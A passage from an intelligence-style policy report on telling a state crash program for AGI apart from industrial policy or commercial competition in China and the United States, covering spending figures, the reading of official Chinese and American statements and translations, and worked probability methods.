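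Estimates of private spending in China vary more. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* forecasts 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) of AI capital spending in 2026, and estimates that China's buildout is 15 to 20 percent the size of America's. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to spend about $100 billion. Bloomberg's estimate for leading internet companies is about $66 billion, according to United Daily News' *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 陸企主要投向硬體*. Some of the difference is probably due to the choice of companies. For example, Rhodium surveyed listed firms, and ByteDance is unlisted.

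Companies spend far more than the national AI fund could. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan and Alibaba 50.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Together, they spent more than twice the fund's entire capital.

Private spending is so large that a government could run a crash program with little money of its own. Washington could reach the historical yardstick by making the four American companies devote a sixth of their 2026 spending to one project, and little of this might appear in the federal accounts at first. Beijing would have to redirect about 60 percent of the spending that Rhodium expects, which would be much harder on the companies. A full-scale Chinese program would therefore probably need new state money, so China's budgets should be somewhat more useful to American analysts than American budgets are to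 Chinese analysts.

A high state share of venture funding doesn't prove much either, because the share can rise when private funding falls, even if the state spends no more than before. In 2024, state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of the new money committed to Chinese venture funds, according to Wang. But private fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and many foreign investors had left because of political tension and new American rules.

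Ordinary changes in companies' spending plans can also be larger than a state program. Fitzgerald's figures for the four American companies rose by at least $80 billion between January and October, about two-thirds of the American yardstick. An analyst who looked only at total spending could easily miss a secret $10 billion project.

### How to read the figures

An announced fund may hold much less money than its name suggests, and may have spent even less. In October 2026 a Chinese official said the 60 billion yuan national AI fund had invested in a batch of good projects. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists only three disclosed direct investments: about 980 million yuan in DeepSeek, 1.4 billion in Kuaishou's video model Kling, and an unstated amount in Moonshot. The two known amounts total 4 percent of the fund. The fund may have made other, undisclosed investments,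 but an analyst who recorded the full 60 billion yuan as spent would greatly overstate its spending.

The guidance fund's 1 trillion yuan is even less certain. Officials expect local governments and private firms to supply the money over 20 years, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. That averages 50 billion yuan a year across all the industries the fund covers. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each of the fund's three regional branches at more than 50 billion yuan, while Wang puts their registered capital at roughly 30 billion to 47 billion.

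American announcements can also mislead Chinese analysts about state spending. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate data center project at the White House, with planned investment of up to $500 billion. An analyst who counted that sum as current state spending would have been wrong, because the money was private and most of it would not be spent for years.

Adding up the sizes of state funds can count the same yuan several times. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* reports that the third phase of the Big Fund helped finance the national AI fund, so adding the AI fund's 60 billion yuan to the third phase's 344 billion gives too high a total. The double counting grows as money passes through regional and city funds. Suppose a central fund of 10 billion yuan puts everything into a regional fund, and a province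 adds 20 billion. The regional fund then puts 15 billion into a city fund, and the city adds 10 billion. The three funds will be announced as 10, 30 and 25 billion yuan, or 65 billion in total, but the governments have contributed only 40 billion.

Local announcements are also very common. *一周产业基金｜北京百亿级国资基金落地；多地布局AI产业基金* (Yao, 2026), a weekly roundup from June, lists new funds in Beijing, Wuhan, Xiamen, Shenzhen and Changsha. Those with a stated size add up to more than 30 billion yuan, half as much as the national AI fund, though several have little to do with AI. An analyst who didn't know how common these announcements are could mistake an ordinary week for a sudden mobilization.

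The terms of the funding matter as much as the amount. Guangzhou's 20-billion-yuan AI fund has to earn at least 4 percent a year, and the city will supply no more than 35 percent of it, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. A manager with that target will look for companies with customers. He would struggle to justify funding several expensive methods at once, as Groves did, when most will probably fail. Wang adds that many Chinese guidance funds are supposed to wait 15 to 20 years for results but in practice seek them much sooner. State bank loans also suit a crash program poorly, because the borrower has to repay them. Grants and government purchases don't have to make a profit, so analysts should give them more weight.

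Some spending will not be listed under AI. The US government hid the Manhattan Project's cost so well that congressional leaders knew almost nothing about the project when they gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check in February 1944. The secretary of war had discouraged other members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites.

A modern government could use its military budget in the same way, but only up to a point. China's official defense budget was about 1.8 trillion yuan in 2025. A program that spent 20 billion yuan in its first year would take up about 1 percent of that and could easily go unnoticed. At 560 billion yuan, it would take up nearly a third, leaving noticeably less for the rest of the armed forces. The US defense budget is around $1 trillion, so a program spending $122 billion would take up about 12 percent.

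A government could also hide AI spending in the accounts of state-owned companies. The Greek news site Liberal.gr reports that companies under China's central government have formed an AI consortium with private firms, universities and research institutes. Its stated priorities are industrial, but any computing the members buy for it would appear in their own accounts, perhaps as ordinary equipment. An analyst could look for a telecom or power company that spends heavily on computing and reports no matching revenue. Suppliers' accounts can help check for both kinds of hidden spending, because the manufacturer still has to make and deliver the chips no matter who pays for them.

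### Changes that would mean more

A sudden transfer of money from several other priorities to one recipient would be much better evidence than a new fund. For example, the Big Fund might cancel investments in chip equipment in the same quarter that cities suspended their vouchers and one lab's budget tripled. Large changes can leave official records. The Pentagon normally has to ask congressional committees before it moves large sums between programs, although requests for classified work can be secret. In China, the legislature's standing committee must approve changes to the central budget during the year. Such changes are unusual but not necessarily sinister. In October 2023 the committee approved 1 trillion yuan of extra bonds, mainly to rebuild after floods and prevent future disasters.

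Beijing might also combine its funds only to reduce waste. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Closing weak local funds and dividing the money among several labs would look like an attempt to make industrial policy more efficient, but giving all of it to one lab would be harder to explain that way.

Lifting cost limits would be another strong sign. Officials might drop a fund's required return for one recipient, pay for competing training methods at the same time, or raise a budget after the project missed its targets. They might also agree to cover whatever a contractor spent and add a fee. The Pentagon often uses such contracts to develop weapons, but they would be more surprising for an ordinary data center, where builders usually work for an agreed price.

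China's published spending doesn't show these changes. The AI fund's three disclosed investments went to competing companies. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." A lab at the center of a program with few cost limits would be unlikely to lack money for training, though a founder who is raising money has reason to emphasize a shortage. In the October funding round, DeepSeek sought nearly $16 billion from state-backed institutions and others. If the state supplied all of it, one lab would receive an amount equal to about a fifth of the Chinese yardstick. However, investors in a company that is preparing to sell shares probably expect a profit.

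A government rescue of failing AI labs could be mistaken for a crash program. Rhodium estimates that revenue from Chinese AI labs covers less than 8 percent of this year's capital spending. Tencent and Alibaba both spent more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, and shares in MiniMax and Zhipu have fallen to roughly a tenth of their peaks. If private investors stopped funding the labs, Beijing might have to support several of them within a few months, and its share of AI spending would jump. An analyst could tell the two apart by checking how the labs spent the money. Labs that had just avoided bankruptcy would probably pay their debts and cut costs, while labs in a crash program would hire more people and order more chips.

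## Leaders' statements and party doctrine

Leaders' statements can offer evidence of intent that budgets and construction rarely provide. Analysts need a method for reading official language, and they also need to check the translations of Chinese texts.

### What wartime propaganda revealed

During the Second World War, analysts at the US Federal Communications Commission studied German broadcasts to infer what Nazi leaders knew and planned. In *Propaganda Analysis* (1959), the political scientist Alexander George compared their inferences with captured German records and found that about four in five of those he could check were correct.

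British analysts had a similar success in 1943, when Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, kept promising revenge for Allied bombing. They reasoned that he would not raise Germans' hopes without a real weapon, or so early that he would have to explain a delay. They concluded that Germany had a new weapon and estimated when it would be ready. V-1 flying bombs began hitting England in June 1944.

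George thought analysts did best when they asked what a propagandist wanted from a particular audience, and what circumstances would make him want it. They often learned more from one unusual phrase, or the sudden absence of a usual one, than from word counts. The method worked on Goebbels because he controlled the German media and would suffer for breaking promises to his own public. It would work less well on a government planning a surprise, which has no reason to prepare its public.

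### Reading a Chinese text

Chinese officials repeat set phrases, called *tifa*, almost word for word. A change in one deserves attention, though the cause may be trivial.

How much attention a statement deserves depends on who makes it and where. The State Council, China's cabinet, can direct ministries and provinces. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, carries authority but is not an order. A scientist interviewed in the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, has less authority, and a company founder speaks only for the company. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese policy partly grows out of debates among scientists and advisers, so an analyst who looks only at Xi Jinping's speeches will miss a good deal.

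The emphasis of a leader's statement can also depend on its audience. When the state security minister wrote about AI in September 2026, his first warning was about threats to China's political system. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), written in English for foreign readers, opened instead with his wish for the technology's "healthy and orderly development".

The best test of a phrase's importance is whether it reappears in orders, budgets and the targets the party uses to judge its officials. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which many translators render as AGI. A month later Beijing's city government issued measures with the same term in the title. The phrase clearly had practical effects, but whether either body meant AGI is less certain.

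### One term, two warnings

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 combines 通用, "general" or "general-purpose", with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". It can therefore mean AGI, or just AI with many uses, such as a chatbot that can also write code. An analyst who reads it as AGI would warn that China's leaders had told officials to pursue human-level AI, but the broader meaning would give little cause for warning.

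The words around a term often make its meaning clear. Most of the examples below come from *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank. The last is from ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026).

| Source | What the term appears with | Likelier meaning |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | "Mathematical models and theory", in a list of research topics | Unclear |
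| Beijing city measures, 2023 | Shared compute, training data and large models, plus "new paths" through robots and brain-inspired systems | Mostly general-purpose AI |
| Anhui province competition, 2023 | Over 300 teams, with subsidies for projects that move to the province | General-purpose AI |
| Industry ministry, June 2025 (通用大模型, "general large models") | A contrast with models built for one industry | General-purpose AI |
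| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Agents with people's core cognitive abilities | AGI |
| ShanghaiTech paper, July 2026 | AI that reaches or exceeds the human level | AGI |

At the industry ministry's meeting, officials were dividing work between general models and specialized ones, as any country with an AI industry might, but Johnson treats the meeting as a sign that Beijing had written AGI into its industrial strategy. His translations also make some phrases sound stronger than they are in Chinese. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to 占领先机, roughly "seize the initiative", which Johnson translates as "seize the decisive opportunity".

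An analyst can reduce these errors by keeping the Chinese term in the report, giving both translations and explaining the choice between them. Chinese also has less ambiguous terms, such as 强人工智能, "strong AI". If officials switched to one of those, the change would be more significant than another use of 通用人工智能.

### The official record since 2017

The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Its only clear mention of 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence) was the research topic in the table, where 通用 ("general") might describe the mathematical models instead of the intelligence. At a Politburo session in 2018, Xi urged scientists to explore AI's "uncharted zones" but did not mention AGI.

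"AI Plus", the State Council's policy of August 2025, is mainly about spreading AI through the economy, government and daily life. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, stresses that it is not a single project (Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). According to Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), the policy calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Officials can use these firm targets to judge one another, but they could meet both without anyone building AGI.

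The current five-year plan continues in the same direction. In October, the People's Daily summarized the plan's AI goals as combining AI with science, industry, culture, welfare and public administration (Zaobao).

In July 2026 Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should always remain under human control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a reference to American chip controls (Mint, 2026). According to HK01's *200多年來首次：中國正在搶佔世界科技革命的制高點*, 29 countries agreed to found a Chinese-led AI organization. The speech is weak evidence either way, because a leader who wants other governments to join his organization would talk about openness and safety whether or not he had a crash program.

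Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, published an article on 13 September in the internet regulator's journal, writing mainly for Chinese officials. He called AI the "core engine" of a technological revolution and the main arena of rivalry between great powers. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to Chinese infrastructure. He urged self-reliance in key technologies, including advanced chips, but did not discuss human extinction or slowing AI down (Shorouk News, 2026, relaying AFP).

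Chen's September article is weak evidence of a change in policy. It gave AI more space than his earlier writing, but its alarm about foreign powers was familiar. In April he had listed six threats to China in *Qiushi*, including the technology contest among great powers, and described AI's effects on the war between the United States, Israel and Iran (Trivium China (2026)).

On 16 November, *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

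Translation is a problem here too. *Qiushi* used 智能爆发, which some Chinese readers take to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, whereas the ShanghaiTech paper uses 智能爆炸 for the English "intelligence explosion". The reference to human survival makes the stronger reading more likely. The idea had already appeared in official writing. In 2025 the internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with people for control, so the main change was that the idea now appeared in *Qiushi*.

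The article is better evidence of what some people in the party believe than of what the state is doing. A government that expected an intelligence explosion might rush to cause one first or try to prevent it, but *Qiushi* called for neither a race nor a slowdown. Three days later Xi met Trump, who afterward announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The article may have been meant to prepare party readers for that agreement.

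The phrase had not obviously spread by the end of the month. On 26 November the head of a think tank linked to China's security services wrote about AI on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he discussed deepfakes, manipulation and biased algorithms, and wanted a national system to detect risks. Around the same time, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI* still described Chinese policy in terms of AI Plus and "secure and controllable" AI. Ten days is a short time for a new phrase to reach orders and budgets, so analysts should check again after the next orders and budgets are issued.

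### What the dispute is about

Johnson believes the party is committed to AGI and sees the spread of AI through the economy as a way to support that work. He relies on official wording, local AGI institutes and competitions, and Beijing's "new national system", its term for mobilizing ministries, labs and companies behind technological goals. Hannas, Chang and their colleagues at CSET reached a similar view largely from research papers, grants and institutes, which are harder to fake than slogans but are weaker evidence of what top leaders have ordered.

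Johnson's use of company statements is less convincing. As evidence of what the party-state believes, he cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chinese companies are ambitious. Mint reported that Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working on AI that improves itself. But both men also have to attract investors and engineers, so their statements may not reflect the party-state's beliefs.

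Other analysts see different priorities in China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that industry constraints and government policy have pushed Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Kyle Chan of Brookings says it is hard to speak of one race because the two countries have such different goals (The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*). Chan also co-wrote RAND's *Full Stack*, which emphasizes industrial uses of AI, so the RAND and Brookings work is not fully independent. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also writes that Beijing has so far favored practical applications, in her introduction to an essay by the Chinese scholar Di in *China's AI Strategy*.

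This side relies on adoption targets, spending on industrial uses and China's shortage of chips. Its weakness is that the shortage could end, and a government that emphasizes applications because it can't train the largest models might then change its priorities.

People who believe China is running a crash program and people who doubt it can both quote the Politburo's April 2025 session. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi told officials there to use the new national system and, in the same sentence, to emphasize applications. Johnson notes that Xi also wanted companies to lead cooperation on innovation, which would be an odd instruction for a project with a single chain of command.

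Johnson could be right that Beijing wants AGI even if there is no crash program, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. None of these texts sets a year for achieving AGI or names a person responsible for it, both of which the sample list requires. Whether China's actions as a whole look more like industrial policy is a separate question.

### American talk on a Chinese list

A Chinese analyst could find many alarming American statements. In 2024 a congressional commission asked for a project modeled on the Manhattan Project. In September 2026 Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." He then renamed AI "Super Intelligence" and created a task force whose leader spoke of the risk of not being first.

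The Chinese writer Mei Yang (2026), in an essay reposted by the Chinese portal Sina, reads the new name as a sign that Washington is turning AI from a commercial field into a national strategic project. Mei compares the Super Intelligence Force to the groups of senior officials that Beijing sets up to push a task through several ministries. The comparison could mislead, because the Chinese groups can give orders across the state, while the American task force has mainly been told to write a report. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that new terminology leaves AI's economic problems unsolved, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

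Checking whether a phrase reappears, the usual test, does not work for "Super Intelligence" because agencies must use the term for every kind of AI. Companies have copied it too, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, now calls data centers "Super Intelligence factories". A deadline would be more revealing, but neither Trump nor the leader of the task force has publicly set a year for AGI.

American leaders' statements are also less coordinated than Goebbels's were. Members of Congress, companies and the president all speak for themselves, and many gain from talking about a race. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, which sells AI services to the Pentagon, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used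 the same argument to seek contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted there, says of Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". An analyst in Beijing should give such an advertisement very little weight and a signed order or an appropriation much more.

### Boasts, home audiences and silence

Boasting can make a program look larger or closer to success than it is. In August, after Beijing had pushed Chinese companies to match Mythos, Z.ai said it had done so. The claim may be true, but it would have pleased officials and investors either way.

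Statements meant for people at home are easy to misread abroad. Trump's remark about leading China came in a post attacking opponents of AI and data centers in the United States. In October the People's Daily answered critics who complained that Chinese AI was being wasted on short video dramas, much as China had supposedly used gunpowder for fireworks. It declared that much of China's AI "gunpowder" was going into guns to attack major problems, which could sound like a military program out of context. A keyword search for AGI would also find the article, because it praised a Shanghai laboratory's "AGI4S" plan as an example of AI for science.

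Calls for caution can also mislead. In February Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the People's Daily that it was better to slow down slightly than to put humanity in danger (人民日报 (2026)). In September the foreign ministry called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering". Only the ministry speaks for the government, though an analyst could quote either statement as "the Chinese position".

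Leaders may also belittle the thing they are trying to build. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, and in January 1955 he approved a program to build the bomb. If Chinese officials mocked America's obsession with AGI, that would be weak evidence that they had no AGI project of their own.

Silence is just as hard to interpret. In 2018 Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that had angered Washington, but Beijing kept supporting the industries it covered. An analyst who relied on counts of the phrase would have wrongly concluded that Beijing was retreating from the plan.

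## Telling a crash program apart from industrial policy and commercial competition

Most signs of a crash program also fit some innocent explanation, so an analyst has to ask which explanation best accounts for all the signs together. Four explanations cover most of what outsiders can see in China and the United States.

### Four explanations

In a crash program, the government itself drives the push for AGI, while under industrial policy it supports a whole industry. In a commercial race with state help, companies compete for customers and investors, and the government helps them with permits, contracts or limits on foreign rivals. In preparation, the government is building the means to start a crash program quickly, such as legal powers over labs, a register of chips or secure sites, but has not yet started one.

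| What to expect | Crash program | Industrial policy | Commercial race with state help | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | One person or body directs research at several labs | Ministries and provinces steer with plans and subsidies | Company executives decide | Executives decide, but officials acquire powers to overrule them |
| Deadlines | A date for AGI | Dates for adoption, output and market size | Product launches and funding rounds | Dates for registers, plans and secure sites |
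| Chip allocation | The project takes chips from other users | Subsidies spread chips widely and favor domestic makers | Chips go to whoever pays | Companies keep their chips, but the state tracks them and could redirect them |
| Openness | The best results disappear from view | Companies publish and sell models to spread their use | Companies advertise results and guard methods | Publication continues under rules that let officials stop it |
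| Tolerance of waste | High, if it saves time | High where local officials compete, though the center objects | As high as investors allow | Some idle capacity held in reserve |

There is an exception on openness, because a government that wants prestige may announce its program, as Kennedy did with Apollo.

Leaders who ask only whether a program exists can easily overlook preparation. Nuclear analysts have had to assess it separately. In 2007, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003 but was at least keeping open the option of developing a weapon. A reader who heard only one of those findings would have underestimated or overestimated the threat.

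A country can combine a crash program, industrial policy and commercial competition, so analysts need a rule for sorting cases. Under one workable rule, a case is a crash program if one authority directs the labs' research toward AGI under a deadline. If no authority does so but the government has deliberately built the means to take over the labs, the case is preparation for a crash program. Any other case is industrial policy if state plans and money shape frontier research more than the market does, and a commercial race if they don't.

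### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique for comparing explanations. The analyst draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then discards evidence that fits every explanation equally well, such as a new data center.

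The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Finally, the analyst checks whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong or faked, and lists future observations that would change the conclusion.

A grid like this could have helped in 2002, because anyone filling in the row for Iraq's aluminum tubes would have had to mark them as consistent with rockets as well as centrifuges.

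But the technique can favor vague explanations, because they are hard to contradict. For example, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster suspects that a large military command complex near Beijing may also house a data center for AGI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that a covert program would hide it. It would, but the lack of evidence still can't make the data center more likely, because analysts would expect to see none whether or not it exists. The idea would be easier to test if it included a sign the site could not readily hide, such as the heat from 100,000 chips.

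Tests of the technique have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, using clues with known statistics. Those told to use the technique did not follow all its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. They were also less likely to use base rates, which here meant how common each tribe was. That is a serious weakness when one explanation starts with a probability of only 5 percent, because the grid has no place to enter that figure.

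A companion study of the same 50 people found that the analysts using the technique were slightly less accurate than the others. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then combining the answers of several analysts. An earlier experiment with 24 people found that the technique reduced confirmation bias, but only among those with no experience of intelligence work.

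These exercises were short and used artificial clues, so they are weak evidence of how the technique performs over months of real reporting. The grid is still a good way to record an argument so that others can check it. For the final judgment, several analysts should each write down a starting probability, weigh the evidence separately and then average their answers.

### Working out the probabilities

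Every number in the following examples is invented to show the method. None is an estimate for China or the United States.

An analyst begins by giving a crash program a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Four indications then arrive. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that it is three times as probable if there is a crash program as if there is none. If the four are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 four times:

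1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, so the odds are 81 to 19, or 81 percent

But the four might all come from one decision, such as a ministry's plan for a weather-forecasting data center, in which case they should count only once. The odds would then be 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

Related indications should often carry a little more weight than that. If each of the other three had a ratio of 1.3 once the analyst knew about the first, the probability would be about 26 percent.

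The starting probability matters just as much:

| Starting probability | Four independent indications | Four indications counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 14% |
| 20% | 95% | 43% |

No crash program for AGI has ever been confirmed, so analysts have no past cases from which to estimate how likely one is before they weigh the evidence. Two analysts who agree about every piece of evidence could still report probabilities of 45 percent and 95 percent because they started from different estimates, so each should state their starting estimate.

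The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose a crash program would produce a certain sign 80 percent of the time, and the innocent explanations would produce it 40 percent of the time. If a thorough search doesn't find the sign, the likelihood ratio is 20 to 60, or one-third, which would bring the 14 percent estimate back down to 5 percent.

A likelihood ratio also depends on which innocent explanations the analyst considers. In the next example, a government orders every owner of a large cluster to register it with a national center that can reassign the chips.

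| Explanation | Probability before the order | Chance of such an order | Probability after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Industrial policy | 40% | 10% | 21% |
| Commercial race with state help | 35% | 5% | 9% |
| Preparation | 20% | 50% | 53% |

To get the last column, the analyst multiplies the two figures in each row and divides each product by the sum of all four. The results add up to 99 because of rounding. An analyst who considered only "program" and "no program" would correctly report that the chance of a program had tripled, but a minister ought to hear first that preparation is now more than three times as likely as a crash program.

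### Why most alarms could be false

An indicator list that works well can still produce mostly false alarms. Take a list that catches 90 percent of crash programs and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent cases, and suppose that 5 percent of cases are real. Out of 1,000 assessments:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No crash program | 95 | 855 | 950 |
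| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are true. The list has a low false alarm rate, but innocent cases outnumber real programs 19 to 1. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since only 5 of those 860 cases are real programs.

Repeated checks increase the risk of a false alarm. If an analyst assessed a country with no crash program every quarter for five years, and each check had an independent 10 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 88 percent. In practice, the same misleading evidence would probably carry over from one quarter to the next, so there would be fewer separate false alarms, but each could last for years.

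Requiring a second alarm from different evidence makes alarms much more reliable. If a second list were just as accurate and fully independent, 81 percent of double alarms would be true. However, requiring both alarms would catch only 81 percent of programs instead of 90. Two lists that both relied on satellite images of the same sites would not be independent, and the second would add much less.

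Some people would act on a low probability anyway. In February 2025, members of the congressional commission that had proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI told Axios (2025) that Washington shouldn't count on its intelligence agencies to reveal that China is further ahead than expected, and should assume that it has to act decisively. Their argument depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. At a 5 percent probability, acting makes sense on average only if a miss would be more than 19 times as bad. A leader may believe that it would be, but that belief doesn't make a crash program more likely.

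### China in late 2026

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Crash program | Talk of a "new national system"; travel controls on leading AI staff; state money in DeepSeek | No public AGI deadline or single commander; Beijing held back H200 chips; labs still release models |
| Industrial policy | Adoption targets, compute vouchers and competing provincial funds | Private companies do most of the frontier research |
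| Commercial race with state help | Labs hire away one another's staff and raise money from the public | Officials influence which chips companies buy and which staff may travel |
| Preparation | Plans for national monitoring and dispatch of compute; officials identify key engineers | Both have other plausible purposes; no public plan to take over labs |

Industrial policy fits the evidence best, though the companies are also racing each other commercially. Beijing's published goals are mostly economic. It wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries, according to RAND. A manufacturing plan that nine government agencies issued in January 2026 includes 2027 targets of 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 demonstration projects, American Affairs reports.

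The subsidies also tend to favor self-reliance over speed. The city of Beijing refunds 40 percent of the cost of renting Chinese-made compute but only 30 percent for foreign compute.

The companies make money in different ways, which would be odd if they were all following one plan. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion article, Zhipu earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by setting up AI for businesses, while MiniMax earns about 70 percent from selling API access abroad. Alibaba gives models away to attract cloud customers.

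Preparation is the next most likely explanation. A national system for dispatching compute and a list of key engineers would both help a government that wanted to take over its labs, but we lack evidence that Beijing created them for that purpose. A crash program looks unlikely on the public evidence, although a small, secret one remains possible.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reached a broadly similar view in August in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy to examine whether China is pursuing AGI, and concludes that China's approach is probably a messy and still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will.

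That reading is sensible but hard to use for warning, because a leader who hears "a mix" still doesn't know how likely a crash program is or what would make it more likely. CNAS was also mainly studying how AGI might affect the balance of power, so it assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed. It recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. Such tracking would improve estimates of what China could do, but it would reveal less about who was giving the orders.

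Johnson disagrees more sharply. He thinks Beijing spreads AI through the economy partly to support its pursuit of AGI. If he is right, adoption targets are not evidence against an interest in AGI, because a state pursuing both adoption and AGI would set them too. This is a fair objection to analysts who treat the spread of factory robots as proof that Beijing doesn't care about AGI.

Johnson's account is less persuasive as an argument for a crash program. Chips running AI models for factory managers can't train a frontier model at the same time, and RAND describes Chinese companies rationing their compute. A crash program would give training priority. Johnson also says that China's pursuit of AGI is not a "quixotic moonshot", so he may be describing something closer to an unusually ambitious industrial policy.

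In October 2025 Johnson also predicted more prescriptive targets for compute, model capability and the use of agents. The January manufacturing plan bears out the part about agents. A target for capability, such as matching the best American model by a given date, would support his view much more strongly, because ordinary industrial policy has less need for one.

American Affairs offers another reason for caution, arguing that China's central government is supporting several approaches to AI and has not settled on one. Some Chinese researchers expect AGI to come from larger language models. Others expect it to come from robots and vehicles that learn from the physical world, an approach that appears in the current five-year plan. If Beijing did choose one approach, a crash program might start in robotics, and analysts watching only the language-model labs could miss its early stages.

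An order giving one official the power to move chips and researchers among DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would change the judgment most. If the order also set a target date for AGI, a crash program would become the leading explanation.

### The United States in late 2026

| Explanation | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Crash program | Trump's "Super Intelligence" language; comparisons with the Manhattan Project; enormous spending | No AGI deadline or state command over labs; Washington licensed advanced chips for China |
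| Industrial policy | A government stake in Intel; the Genesis Mission's shared computing platform | Companies choose the research and pay for most of it |
| Commercial race with state help | Private investment, rival products and a preference for voluntary rules | Washington has restricted access to finished models |
| Preparation | A House proposal to assess a centralized AGI project; existing emergency powers over industry | The Senate has not agreed to the proposal; no order to pool labs' chips or staff |

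The American case looks most like a commercial race with state help. The clearest recent evidence against a single command is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the dispute as proof that the United States has no settled balance of power between AI companies and the state. In a crash program, the government would be unlikely to push away one of its best labs, and the lab would have little room to refuse. But the dispute also showed that officials were willing to pressure a lab heavily, which makes a later takeover somewhat easier to imagine.

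Some Chinese observers see American policy as more deliberately planned. An essay in China-US Focus describes a continuous effort to lead in AGI from the Obama administration through Trump's first term to the policy package of July 2025. It presents the Stargate data center project as the cornerstone of a January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure, but President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. Trump revoked the order in July, so American policy has been less continuous than a list of official documents suggests.

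The case that Washington is preparing is stronger. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, claims that the Trump administration was working closely with the leading labs so that the government could take control as AGI drew near. No published order sets out such a plan, but some labs' engineers now work with intelligence agencies, and the House wants the Pentagon to study a centralized project. An analyst in Beijing should rate preparation as the second most likely explanation, and more likely than it was a year ago.

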